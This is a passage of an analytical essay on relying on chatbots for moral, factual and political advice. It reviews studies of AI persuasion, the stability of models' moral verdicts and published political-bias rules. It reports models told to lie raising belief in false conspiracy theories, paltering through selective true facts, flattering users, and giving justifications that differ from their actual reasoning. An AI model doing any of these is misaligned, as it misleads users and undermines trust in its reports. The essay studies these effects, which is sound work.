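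This explanation fits the bad record in the second experiment and the absurd reasons in the third. It also fits the finding that participants said good reasons had made them rethink their answers more than the bare recommendation had, yet their answers changed by a similar amount in both cases. In the first experiment, participants rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100 and that of the altruistic advice at 79. In the second experiment, the selfish advice changed answers more, although most people had started on the altruistic side and so had more room to move towards selfishness.

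But the third experiment doesn't show that people were deferring, because a bare recommendation can also make someone think, as Billy's question about the statistics could make Sonja check her own analysis. A participant who read that she should sell the laptop for more money may have asked herself how much a promise to an uncle is worth, and changed her mind for her own reasons. Landes would call that inspiration, and it would move her slider just as deference would.

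The bare recommendation also came with a reason, because the summary that followed it repeated that the laptop could fetch $300 online, which is the main reason for selling it there. The "good" reasons were mostly ones participants could have thought of themselves, such as that an extra $100 would be useful. If people already had the relevant reasons in mind, hearing them again would have had little effect, however carefully they weighed them.

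The evidence is also limited because one version of GPT-4o wrote all the advice and every participant was an online volunteer in the UK. The test of reasons used only selfish advice, so we don't know whether people would want better reasons before agreeing to make a sacrifice. Landes and colleagues add that they don't know how long the changes last and that people may respond differently to other kinds of dilemma.

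The absurd reasons, such as magic squirrels, are also easy to reject. They don't show whether people would spot an unsound argument that sounds sensible, the kind that should worry Anna most. An experiment on whether people's judgment protects them would need to include mistakes that a reasonable person might miss.

### When the content makes the difference

The results look very different when the subject is conspiracy theories. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that a short conversation with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent on average. The effect was still there two months later. In *Just the Facts* (2026), the same researchers looked for its cause by testing several versions of the conversation that each changed one feature.

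Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, gave their evidence for it and rated, from 0 to 100, how confident they were that it was true. They then discussed it with GPT-4, which responded to their evidence. After the discussion, participants rated their confidence again.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not to persuade | 11.6 |
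| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or argument | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly less effective than the standard one. With about 130 people in most groups, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so some of the other features may matter a little.

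When the AI couldn't use evidence, it still said that the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and emotional appeals, such as asking participants to think about the victims of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. If people had simply followed the AI's verdict, this version should have worked nearly as well as the others.

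In a further experiment with GPT-5.2, participants' belief in their theory fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, 11.8 points after a single message tailored to the theory, and 1.4 points after a conversation about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Rating the belief twice therefore explains little of the drop, and people didn't need a long conversation to change their minds.

As with moral advice, the source's identity seems to matter little. Costello and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Esther Boissin and others, in which people who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their minds about as much as people who knew they were talking to an AI. Across three experiments, each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale increased the effect by about 2 points. But even people with fairly low trust reduced their belief by about 11 points more than the comparison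 group.

These people were only partly weighing the AI's reasons for themselves. In one conversation, the AI explained that the flag the Apollo astronauts planted on the moon had a horizontal rod along its top edge to hold it out. A participant can see for herself that a rod would make a flag stick out where there is no wind. But the argument depends on there having been a rod, and unless she looks that up, she has to take the AI's word for it.

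Conspiracy believers therefore respond to what the AI tells them, not just to its verdict, but their new beliefs may still depend on whether it is telling the truth.

### Do false arguments work as well as true ones?

If people take an AI's facts on trust, invented facts might persuade them too. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers told an AI to argue for or against it. In most versions, the instructions allowed the AI to lie. An automated fact-check classified 91 per cent of the theories as false.

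| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

On average, a model that could lie raised belief in mostly false theories about as much as it lowered it. This is close to the imagined case in which Anna's judgment adds nothing because she accepts sound and unsound arguments equally often. In the experiment with the unsafeguarded GPT-4o, participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as slightly stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5). They also said the arguments for the theories contained more information that was new to them.

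Participants showed some preference for truth. With the unsafeguarded GPT-4o, 16 per cent of those who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points towards the AI's position, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. In a later experiment, people wrote a social media post about the theory and said how likely they were to share it. Arguments against the theory made them much less willing to share posts supporting it, while arguments for it had little effect. People may apply a higher standard to what they say in public than to what they believe privately, perhaps because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation.

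Truth had its largest advantage when the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The share of its claims for the conspiracy theories that were clearly false fell from 23 to 6 per cent. Its arguments for the theories became less than half as effective, while its arguments against them worked almost as well as before. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was meant to support a theory, it didn't, and it often argued against the theory once it began setting out accurate facts.

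GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without being told to be accurate. It usually argued against the theory even when instructed to argue for it, and belief fell by 14 points in those conversations.

These results count against the claim that a source's indifference to truth is irrelevant to people who consider its reasons. The participants had reasons to consider, and many presumably considered them, but their final beliefs depended a great deal on whether anything constrained the AI to be truthful. Landes and his co-authors could fairly reply that anyone who accepts an unverified fact is deferring about that fact, so their claim was never meant to cover such cases. But then the claim covers much less of the advice people get, since most arguments about the world include facts that the listener hasn't checked.

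Telling an AI to make only accurate statements doesn't solve the whole problem either. GPT-4o still raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points under that instruction. In the quarter of conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate, its arguments for the theories still raised belief by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. Costello and colleagues suggest that the AI was paltering. It could stress suspicious details and leave out the ordinary explanation, much as Anna's chatbot mentioned clause nine but not clause fourteen.

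Hearing the other side helped. After the unsafeguarded GPT-4o had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and an AI rebutted its false claims in another conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This is encouraging for people who regularly ask a chatbot for the opposing case. But the conditions favored the rebuttal, because it came last and participants already knew that the first AI had deceived them.

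The models in these experiments were also following instructions to take a side. A person who asks an ordinary question about the moon landings is much more likely to get an accurate answer. The paper quotes a review which concluded that fears of ChatGPT acting as a "bullshit generator" had not come true on prominent and widely discussed scientific issues. The experiments show how little protection listeners have when a model misleads them, but they don't measure how often that happens.

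### Persuading with more facts

A chatbot can also produce facts much faster than a person can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to persuade others of positions on ten British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the questions and had about eight hours of paid research time.

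Human persuaders raised agreement by 8.3 percentage points compared with a non-political chat, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the humans did. Of the people who had initially opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group.

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it became 4.2 points less persuasive and did no better than debaters who had been coached for about eight hours with the help of the AI that beat them. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come largely from how much it can say, and either side in a dispute could use it.

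This result differs from that of the conspiracy experiments, in which halving the length of the AI's replies did not detectably weaken their effect. But Hackenburg and colleagues cut the replies much further, to about a sixth of their usual length, and also slowed them down. In addition, the conspiracy experiment could not have reliably detected a loss as small as 4 points. The two results are compatible if the first few relevant facts produce most of the effect and later ones add a little more.

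People also acted on what the AI told them. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

People may have been right to be persuaded, since someone who hears six good reasons should usually change her mind more than someone who hears one. But in a fast exchange of long messages, people have less time to check whether the reasons are true or to ask what the persuader has left out.

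### Why might moral and factual advice work differently?

In both the moral and the factual experiments, it made little difference whether people thought the advice came from an AI or a person. The experiments differed in how much the content mattered. The bare recommendation about the laptop and the car had about 70 per cent of the effect of the version with good reasons. In the conspiracy experiment, an AI that couldn't use evidence or argument had only about 35 per cent of its usual effect.

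Some of this contrast may be due to chance. Removing the evidence reduced the effect on conspiracy beliefs by about 7 points (uncertainty range roughly 3 to 11), while removing the reasons in the moral experiment reduced the effect by about 3 points (−1 to 7). These ranges overlap, so the true difference between the two reductions could be quite small. The trolley experiment is harder to explain by chance, because deleting the argument didn't reduce the advice's effect at all.

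The people and the questions also differed. The conspiracy believers in *Just the Facts* initially rated their belief at about 80 out of 100, and many had their own evidence that the AI had to address. The dilemmas in the moral experiments, such as the one about a laptop promised to an uncle, were hypothetical, so participants could change their answers without consequences. If Krügel and colleagues are right about the trolley problem, some people were also glad to let anyone decide it for them.

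Most likely, though, the conspiracy believers learned something new. Most of them probably didn't know about the rod in the flag, whereas everyone already knew that $300 is more than $200. If so, people in both kinds of experiment may have been equally willing to consider reasons, but the moral advice didn't give them any worth considering.

Researchers could test this by adding a relevant new fact to the moral advice. For example, AdviceAI could tell some participants that the uncle planned to resell the laptop online for $300 himself. If that changed their answers much more than a recommendation without reasons did, it would show that reasons can matter in moral advice when they are new. The participants would still have to trust AdviceAI about the uncle's plan.

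## What does the critique mean for advice on moral and political questions?

Asking the uncle could settle whether he planned to resell the laptop, but not whether keeping a promise to him matters more than an extra $100. Questions like the second are contested, meaning that informed people disagree about them and have no agreed answers to check against. Relying on a chatbot for these questions is harder to justify, because we can't use its record to check that it gets them right.

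### No answer key

Anna can find out how reliable a chatbot is about trains by checking its answers at the station. If she asks it 100 moral questions and agrees with 95 of its answers, she learns only that it shares most of her views. It could still be unreliable, because she would also agree with a chatbot that made the same mistakes she does.

Using an expert's answers instead leaves the question of which expert to trust. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program designed to advise doctors on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. A medical ethicist trained it by rating how each possible response bore on four duties, such as respecting the patient's autonomy, and then marking the right response. The program needed one answer per case, so it couldn't learn from two trainers who disagreed. At best, it predicted what its own trainer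 would say. But medical ethicists disagree about cases, principles and whole frameworks, so a doctor would still need a reason to prefer that trainer to the others. *Limitations of Computational Morality* adds that talk of artificial moral experts assumes that moral expertise is possible, which needs defending.

A source's record can still be evidence against it. Suppose a chatbot answers each of 100 yes-or-no moral questions twice and contradicts itself on 14 of them. If each question has one right answer, at least 14 of its 200 answers are wrong, even if we don't know which. But it could be right about all of the other 86 questions or wrong about all of them. Consistency tests can therefore show that a chatbot is a bad adviser but not that it is a good one, so much more depends on how well Anna can judge what it tells her.

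### An argument about refugees

Suppose she asks whether her country should admit more refugees, and the chatbot gives her this argument.

1. Ten thousand refugees in camps abroad are in serious danger.
2. If Anna's country doesn't admit them, they will stay in danger.
3. Admitting them would cost the country's people little.
4. A country that can protect people from serious danger at little cost to its own people ought to do so.
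5. So Anna's country ought to admit them.

The chatbot's indifference to truth doesn't stop Anna from checking that the conclusion follows from the four premises, or from judging the fourth, a claim about value, by testing it on other cases. She may think that a passer-by ought to pull a drowning child out of a pond even if it ruins his shoes, and then ask whether countries have the same kind of duty. She may also notice that if each group of ten thousand costs little, the premise seems to apply to the next group too, and decide to accept it only up to some limit.

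Anna can't check the first premise from her own experience, because she has never been to the camps. She can read reports from the United Nations refugee agency, but then she is taking the agency's word instead of the chatbot's. That is still better, because the agency has staff in many camps and other people can challenge its reports.

The second premise is a prediction about what would otherwise happen. It would be false if another country were about to admit the refugees, or if paying for better security would make the camps safe. Experts might disagree about this, and Anna can't settle it by reflecting.

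The third premise mixes fact and value. Suppose the chatbot says admitting the refugees would cost £200 million in the first year, in a country of 50 million people. Anna can work out that this is £4 per resident, but she has to look up the £200 million or take it on trust. She also has to decide whether an average of £4 is "little" if most of the refugees would go to two towns that are already short of housing.

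If she is 80 per cent confident in each of the three premises that contain factual claims, and their truth is independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. She could follow every step and fully accept the principle, yet be only slightly more confident than not that the argument is sound, though its conclusion might still be right for some other reason. If remembering that the chatbot is indifferent to truth lowered her confidence in each premise to 60 per cent, the figure would fall to about 22 per cent.

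The chatbot's indifference is therefore irrelevant to the principle and the logic of this argument, but not to its facts.

### Should anyone defer on moral questions?

Some philosophers think that Anna shouldn't take anyone's word for the fourth premise, even if the source is excellent. Alison Hills, whose account of moral teaching Landes drew on, gives an example in a 2009 paper. Eleanor enjoys meat but has realised that eating it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but argues that Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why it is wrong and to work out what follows in similar cases. Hills thinks understanding matters because people need it to do the right thing for the right reasons.

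Robert Howell's 2014 paper *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* imagines an app that gives the correct answer to any moral question. Howell worries about the user's character. If the app told Anna to forgive her brother, she might ring him and say the right words. But she might still resent him, because her new belief would have little connection with her feelings and other beliefs, whereas a forgiving person would see for herself why she should ring.

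In a 2012 paper, Paulina Sliwa defends moral deference, arguing that we often rely on other people's moral judgment and are often right to. Suppose Anna is angry with her brother and so has reason to think that her view of their quarrel is distorted. If she wants to treat him fairly and a sensible friend sees the quarrel more clearly, she may do best to take the friend's word. Sliwa thinks that when moral deference does seem objectionable, the fault usually lies in the person's need to ask rather than in the act of asking. For example, it would be disturbing if someone had to ask a friend whether cruelty to children is wrong.

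The objections from Hills and Howell don't depend on the claim that chatbots are bullshitters, since Howell's app never makes a mistake. They would apply even to a chatbot that cared deeply about truth. They also don't rule out Anna deferring to a chatbot about the cost of admitting refugees, because they concern moral claims and not ordinary facts.

Sliwa's defence does depend on the source, because Anna needs a reason to think that her adviser judges better than she does. She may have known her friend for years and seen how he treats people, but she has no comparable evidence about a chatbot. She also has most reason to defer when her own judgment is biased in her favour, and chatbots tend to flatter their users, which gives them much the same bias. Even if Sliwa is right about friends, her argument gives Anna little reason to defer to a chatbot about a quarrel.

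### Help without authority

A philosopher who is no better than Anna at telling right from wrong may be better at working out what her principles imply. He might point out that a duty to protect people from serious danger would cover people fleeing a famine, whom the 1951 Refugee Convention doesn't count as refugees unless they also face persecution. She can see that this follows, then decide whether to accept it or give up the principle. He leaves that choice to her, so she doesn't have to treat him as a moral authority.

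A language model may be able to help in the same way. Its indifference to truth matters less here, because Anna can check an implication by thinking about it. But, as with the clauses of the lease, it could still mislead her by mentioning some implications and leaving out others.

"Epistemic heed" is a middle course between deferring to a source and ignoring it. Someone who heeds a source treats its opinion as a reason to think again, but does not adopt the opinion just because the source gave it. If a chatbot tells Anna that she was partly to blame for a quarrel with her brother, she might reread her messages to him and try to imagine how he took them. If she still thinks she did nothing wrong, she can keep her view.

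How seriously Anna should take the chatbot's advice depends on when it tends to disagree with her. Suppose there is a fact about who is to blame in a quarrel, and that a flattering chatbot criticises 30 per cent of users who are to blame and 5 per cent of those who aren't, and reassures the rest. If Anna starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that she is to blame, criticism should raise this to 0.15 / 0.175, or about 86 per cent. Reassurance should lower it only to 0.35 / 0.825, or about 42 per cent. She should therefore take the chatbot's criticism much more seriously than its reassurance. These figures are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones exactly without a way to check who is to blame, but the same reasoning applies to any adviser who seldom criticises.

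### Do people think the advice is good?

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's moral advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes "The Ethicist", an advice column in the *New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. In an earlier study, people also slightly preferred GPT-3.5-turbo's moral explanations to those of ordinary Americans.

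The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the choice of raters. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, he says that someone reading quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah has thought about at length. He thinks it is wrong to assume that the average verdict of casual online raters is more reliable than Appiah's judgment.

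*Can AI Provide Ethical Advice* (2023) partly meets this objection. It compared Appiah's answers to 20 dilemmas from the same column with GPT-4's. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the raters were 100 people recruited online, 69 MBA students and 18 people with experience in ethics (four pastors, a rabbi and 13 academics). None of them knew which answers came from the model. Their ratings showed no significant difference in value between the two sets of advice. With only 18 experts, though, the study could easily have missed a difference that only experts would notice.

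The raters may also have been responding to style. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations without knowing who wrote them. The raters preferred GPT-4's evaluations to those written by people. But undergraduates wrote the human texts, and *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues in reply that GPT-4's style explains its advantage. The 2023 study reduced this problem by giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's prose to imitate. Even so, Christian Terwiesch, one of its researchers, told Scientific American that it is hard to separate the appeal of the advice from the way the model delivers it.

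Developers also train chatbots on people's ratings, so we should expect people to rate the chatbots' advice highly whether or not it is sound. A study based on such ratings can establish only "perceived" expertise, which is all that Dillion and colleagues' title claims.

Comparing a chatbot with Appiah may not be a good test either. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* describes experiments in which people learned a word-search game. Because the game has a score, the researchers could measure whether advice helped. People advised by the best players did no better than people advised by weak players, so even expertise doesn't guarantee good advice.

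### Does the verdict depend on how someone tells the story?

Without a way to score moral verdicts as right or wrong, researchers can at least check whether a model gives the same verdict when the situation stays the same. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested this with 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) judged whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault. The researchers then changed the posts or the instructions and counted how often the verdict changed.

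| What changed | Verdicts that changed (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (model asked three times) | 8.3 |
| A trivial detail, such as the weather | 7.5 |
| A cue about blame, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8 |
| The point of view or style of the narration | 24.3 |
| Model asked to explain before giving its verdict | 22.8 |
| Same instructions, moved to a separate system message | 22.5 |
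| Model shown the post with no instructions | 55.0 |

Trivial details made no more difference than chance variation. Retelling the story made a large difference, although two reviewers who checked 100 of the rewritten posts agreed that all of them kept the central conflict. The researchers acknowledge that a retelling can subtly change how responsible someone seems, so some of that difference may be reasonable.

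It is harder to think of a good reason for a verdict to change just because the same instructions were moved. The largest figure, 55 per cent, is less reliable because, without instructions, the models wrote ordinary advice that another model had to translate into a verdict. Two people who did the same for a sample of replies chose the same category only 66 per cent of the time, though they agreed 89 per cent of the time on whether the reply blamed the narrator.

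The blame figures are therefore more informative, and they are troubling for advice. With the standard instructions, the models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2 per cent of cases. They did so in 9.2 per cent of cases when they saw only the post, as they would if a user typed her problem into a chatbot.

In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine often made her anxious. Three of the four models found nobody at fault. The researchers then replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four blamed him. Claude now called him "paternalistic". He had treated his girlfriend the same way in both versions, so his closing sentence should have made little difference to whether he was wrong to question her. Simple flattery doesn't explain the change, since defending himself made the verdict worse.

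Verdicts were least stable when blame was shared or absent. Across all the changes to the posts, the models changed 54 per cent of their "nobody at fault" verdicts, compared with 9 per cent of their verdicts that the other party was at fault. So someone with an obvious grievance will probably get a stable answer, while someone whose case is unclear, and who needs advice more, may get an answer that depends on how she happened to describe it.

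Models designed to reason at length did only slightly better. Changes to the instructions altered 19.4 per cent of their verdicts.

### Which comes first, the reasons or the verdict?

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that we should regard the models' explanations as "verdict-conditioned rationalizations". In their standard test, the model wrote its verdict before its explanation, so the written explanation couldn't have influenced the verdict. This order doesn't prove that the explanation is false, because the considerations it mentions may still have influenced the verdict inside the model. But when the models had to explain first, more than a fifth of their verdicts were different, so writing out the reasons apparently changed some of the decisions.

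In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) gave nine models 200 ambiguous dilemmas and compared the reasoning each model produced before its verdict with the justification it then gave the user. A judge model identified each argument's type, such as an argument from consequences or from an established rule, and asked the critical questions for that type. Two judge models then scored the answers on whether the claims were acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion. A model could score well whatever its verdict, so the researchers didn't need an answer key.

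Most of the models defended their verdicts quite well, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 each failed at least one criterion in about half of their defences. They more often weakened their claims under questioning until the claims no longer supported the verdict than contradicted themselves, which they seldom did.

Each model whose reasoning the researchers could read gave the user a different type of argument from the one in its prior reasoning on at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Arguments from consequences made up about 8 per cent of the reasoning and 16 per cent of the justifications given to users. The justifications were slightly harder to defend than the reasoning, typically by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the mismatches may be classification errors, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone classified the arguments. For two models, the researchers had only the company's summary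 of the reasoning. Still, the results suggest that a user who reads a chatbot's reasons often doesn't learn how it reached its verdict.

A reason can be good even if the model produced it after the verdict. If the chatbot tells the man with the anxious girlfriend that she is an adult who can decide what to drink, he can see that this is true and that it matters. But he can't treat the argument as a sign that the chatbot weighed the case and found this side stronger. If he had ended his post differently, it might have given him an equally fluent argument for the opposite verdict. He could test this by asking again as if he were the girlfriend.

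### Can models identify what matters?

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) gives a more favourable picture. It reanalyses MoReBench, a test in which professional philosophers listed criteria for a good answer to each moral dilemma. One criterion might be that the answer considers the effect on a patient's family. Ordinary answers from leading models typically met only 60 to 75 per cent of the criteria. Zhu and Lazar point out that the philosophers had a different task, which was to list what matters rather than to write advice.

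They therefore asked models to list criteria for 100 of the dilemmas. The lists from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of what the philosophers had included. Even Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, covered 86.2 per cent with its list, but only 53.5 per cent with its ordinary answers.

The lists from the 11 models also contained 5,748 points that the philosophers had missed, more than twice the 2,542 points that the philosophers included and the models missed. But nearly half of the models' additional points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. The philosophers contributed slightly more of the unique points about consequences, harms and benefits than the models did.

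Zhu and Lazar also had GPT-5.4 find and rewrite criteria that were too narrow by the test's own standards, and another model reviewed the changes. The rewrite altered 44 per cent of the criteria, and the models' average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3. This shows that the original scores partly reflected how the philosophers had worded their criteria. The increase is weaker evidence that the models reason well, because looser criteria are easier to meet. The small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 on the revised test, almost the same as GPT-5.4, so the test may no longer distinguish good moral reasoning from adequate coverage.

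For Anna, the most useful result is the gap between the considerations a model can list and the ones it includes in its advice. A chatbot that leaves out an important consideration may well be able to name it when asked. She could ask for everything that bears on forgiving her brother before she asks what to do, and then weigh the considerations herself. Zhu and Lazar caution that their results concern tidy written dilemmas, and that a model may still fail when it has to work out which details matter.

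### Does rewarding good arguments improve the verdicts?

If models can recognise good moral arguments, developers might train them to produce better ones. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried this at Google DeepMind with a small model, Gemma-4 4B. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to confirm that nobody could fulfil both conflicting duties in each. The model wrote eight arguments at a time from an assigned point of view, such as utilitarianism. It then compared them in pairs, and the researchers rewarded it for the arguments it judged best.

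The model judged arguments reasonably well. Its choice between arguments that people had already rated matched the human preference 78.5 per cent of the time, counting only cases where it chose the same argument regardless of their order. The table compares its performance on separate tests before and after training.

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places | 14.3 | 6.6 |
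| Advice is indirect or hedged | 25.5 | 6.2 |
| Model sides with whoever tells the story, from both sides of a dispute | 45.3 | 44.0 |
| Model accepts the assumptions in the user's account | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Model picks the right moral of a fable from five options | 56.5 | 53.4 |

The model became more consistent and more direct. It used "must" and "should" much more often and wrote less about causes and concessions. But it still sided with both parties to a dispute almost as often as before, and it did slightly worse on the fables, the only test here with clear right answers.

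If each dilemma has one right answer, the contradictions that appear when the options are swapped mean that at least about 7 per cent of the original verdicts were wrong, and at least about 3 per cent of the later ones. The minimum fell, but the true error rate could have stayed the same or risen.

The researchers tested one small model and trained each version only once, so larger models might respond differently. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of judging advice by how well it is argued. Training made the model sound as if it had reached a firm conclusion, but it was no less likely to accept the user's side of the story, so its new confidence was not a sign of better judgment.

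### Can methods carry over from questions with answers?

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, is more hopeful. It proposes that developers find methods that make AI more accurate on questions we can check, then use them on questions we can't. Similarly, if a historian is careful with sources on every point we can verify, we trust her more on the points we can't.

The proposal is promising for the factual parts of contested questions. Developers could test whether a method improves predictions of what refugee programmes will cost by comparing the predictions with the programmes' later accounts. If the method worked for many countries and policies, Anna would have good reason to trust an estimate that nobody could yet check.

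It is less clear how a method could earn trust on the principle that countries ought to protect people in danger. One candidate is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. Henselmans and colleagues note that debate has helped judges find the correct answer in reading comprehension, mathematics and coding, but that researchers in those experiments assigned one side an answer they knew was wrong. On a contested question, nobody knows which side is wrong. The debate may still reveal the best arguments, but a win for one side is weaker evidence that it is right.

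In August 2026 the philosopher Brian Leiter raised a more basic objection, that answering questions of value requires human feeling. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice* reports a related objection, that an adviser must be open to experiences such as joy and suffering to make moral judgments. If these objections are right, a method that makes a system excellent at predicting harms may not give it the ability to judge which harms matter.

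Defenders of Forethought's proposal could reply that an adviser can know a great deal about feelings without having them, since people have described grief, shame and relief in great detail and models learn from those descriptions. First-hand accounts seem to contain useful information. Scientific American describes a speed-dating experiment in which students predicted more accurately how much they would enjoy a date after reading another student's account of a date with the same person than after reading that person's profile. A chatbot can pass on such accounts without having had the experience itself.

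But judging how much people's feelings should count is different from knowing what those feelings are, and Leiter's objection is strongest when a chatbot makes that judgment. The objection gives Anna a reason not to defer to a chatbot about value, though it gives her much less reason to ignore the considerations the chatbot suggests, because she can supply the feeling herself. If the chatbot asks how she would feel if her brother died before they spoke again, she can answer from her own experience.

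### What do OpenAI and Anthropic promise on politics?

Both companies publish rules for how their models should handle political topics. In its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them to be honest, to take an objective point of view by default and not to steer users towards an agenda. Where people disagree, the models should give a fair account of the significant views, especially those with reliable sources behind them.

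In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to state only what it believes to be true and to express no more or less confidence than it has. Anthropic also wants people across the political spectrum to be able to see Claude as fair. By default, Claude should give balanced information, use neutral terms and avoid volunteering opinions on divisive political issues, as most professionals do with the public. This reticence applies only to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly.

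These rules don't require models to be indifferent to truth. But they describe what the companies want, and the companies' tests measure only part of it. In October 2025 OpenAI described a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from different political angles, some neutral and some emotionally charged. Another model graded the answers for five faults: giving political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, and refusing to engage without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 per cent less bias than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use showed any sign of it. The second figure is low partly because most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics.

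Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair made the same request from opposite sides, such as for an essay supporting a policy and one opposing it. A grading model checked whether the two replies were equally thorough and engaged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 94 per cent of the pairs and Claude Opus 4.1 on 95 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 89 per cent for GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the main grader, although Anthropic tried others, including one from OpenAI. Both companies were testing their own products with measures they had designed, and the models date from 2025.

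A chatbot could pass such a test and still be a bullshitter. Suppose it writes one essay for admitting more refugees and one against, each with 20 factual claims, and invents five in each. The essays are equally thorough and unreliable. A chatbot that stuck to the evidence might do worse on the test if the evidence strongly favoured one side, because its two essays would differ in strength. Neither test mainly checks whether the facts in the answers are true.

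Arguing both sides makes the charge of bullshit less serious in one respect. If Anna asks for the best case on each side, the chatbot isn't pretending to believe either conclusion. As in Frankfurt's bull session, everyone knows that the speaker is trying out a position. But Anna will probably still take the figures in each essay as fact.

Balance also helps because a chatbot chooses which considerations a listener sees. Anna can better judge the principle about protecting refugees if she has read a strong case against it, and no answer key could settle whether the principle is right. But to judge whether admitting refugees would cost the country little, she also needs to know whether the £200 million figure is right, and two equally persuasive essays could both be wrong about it.
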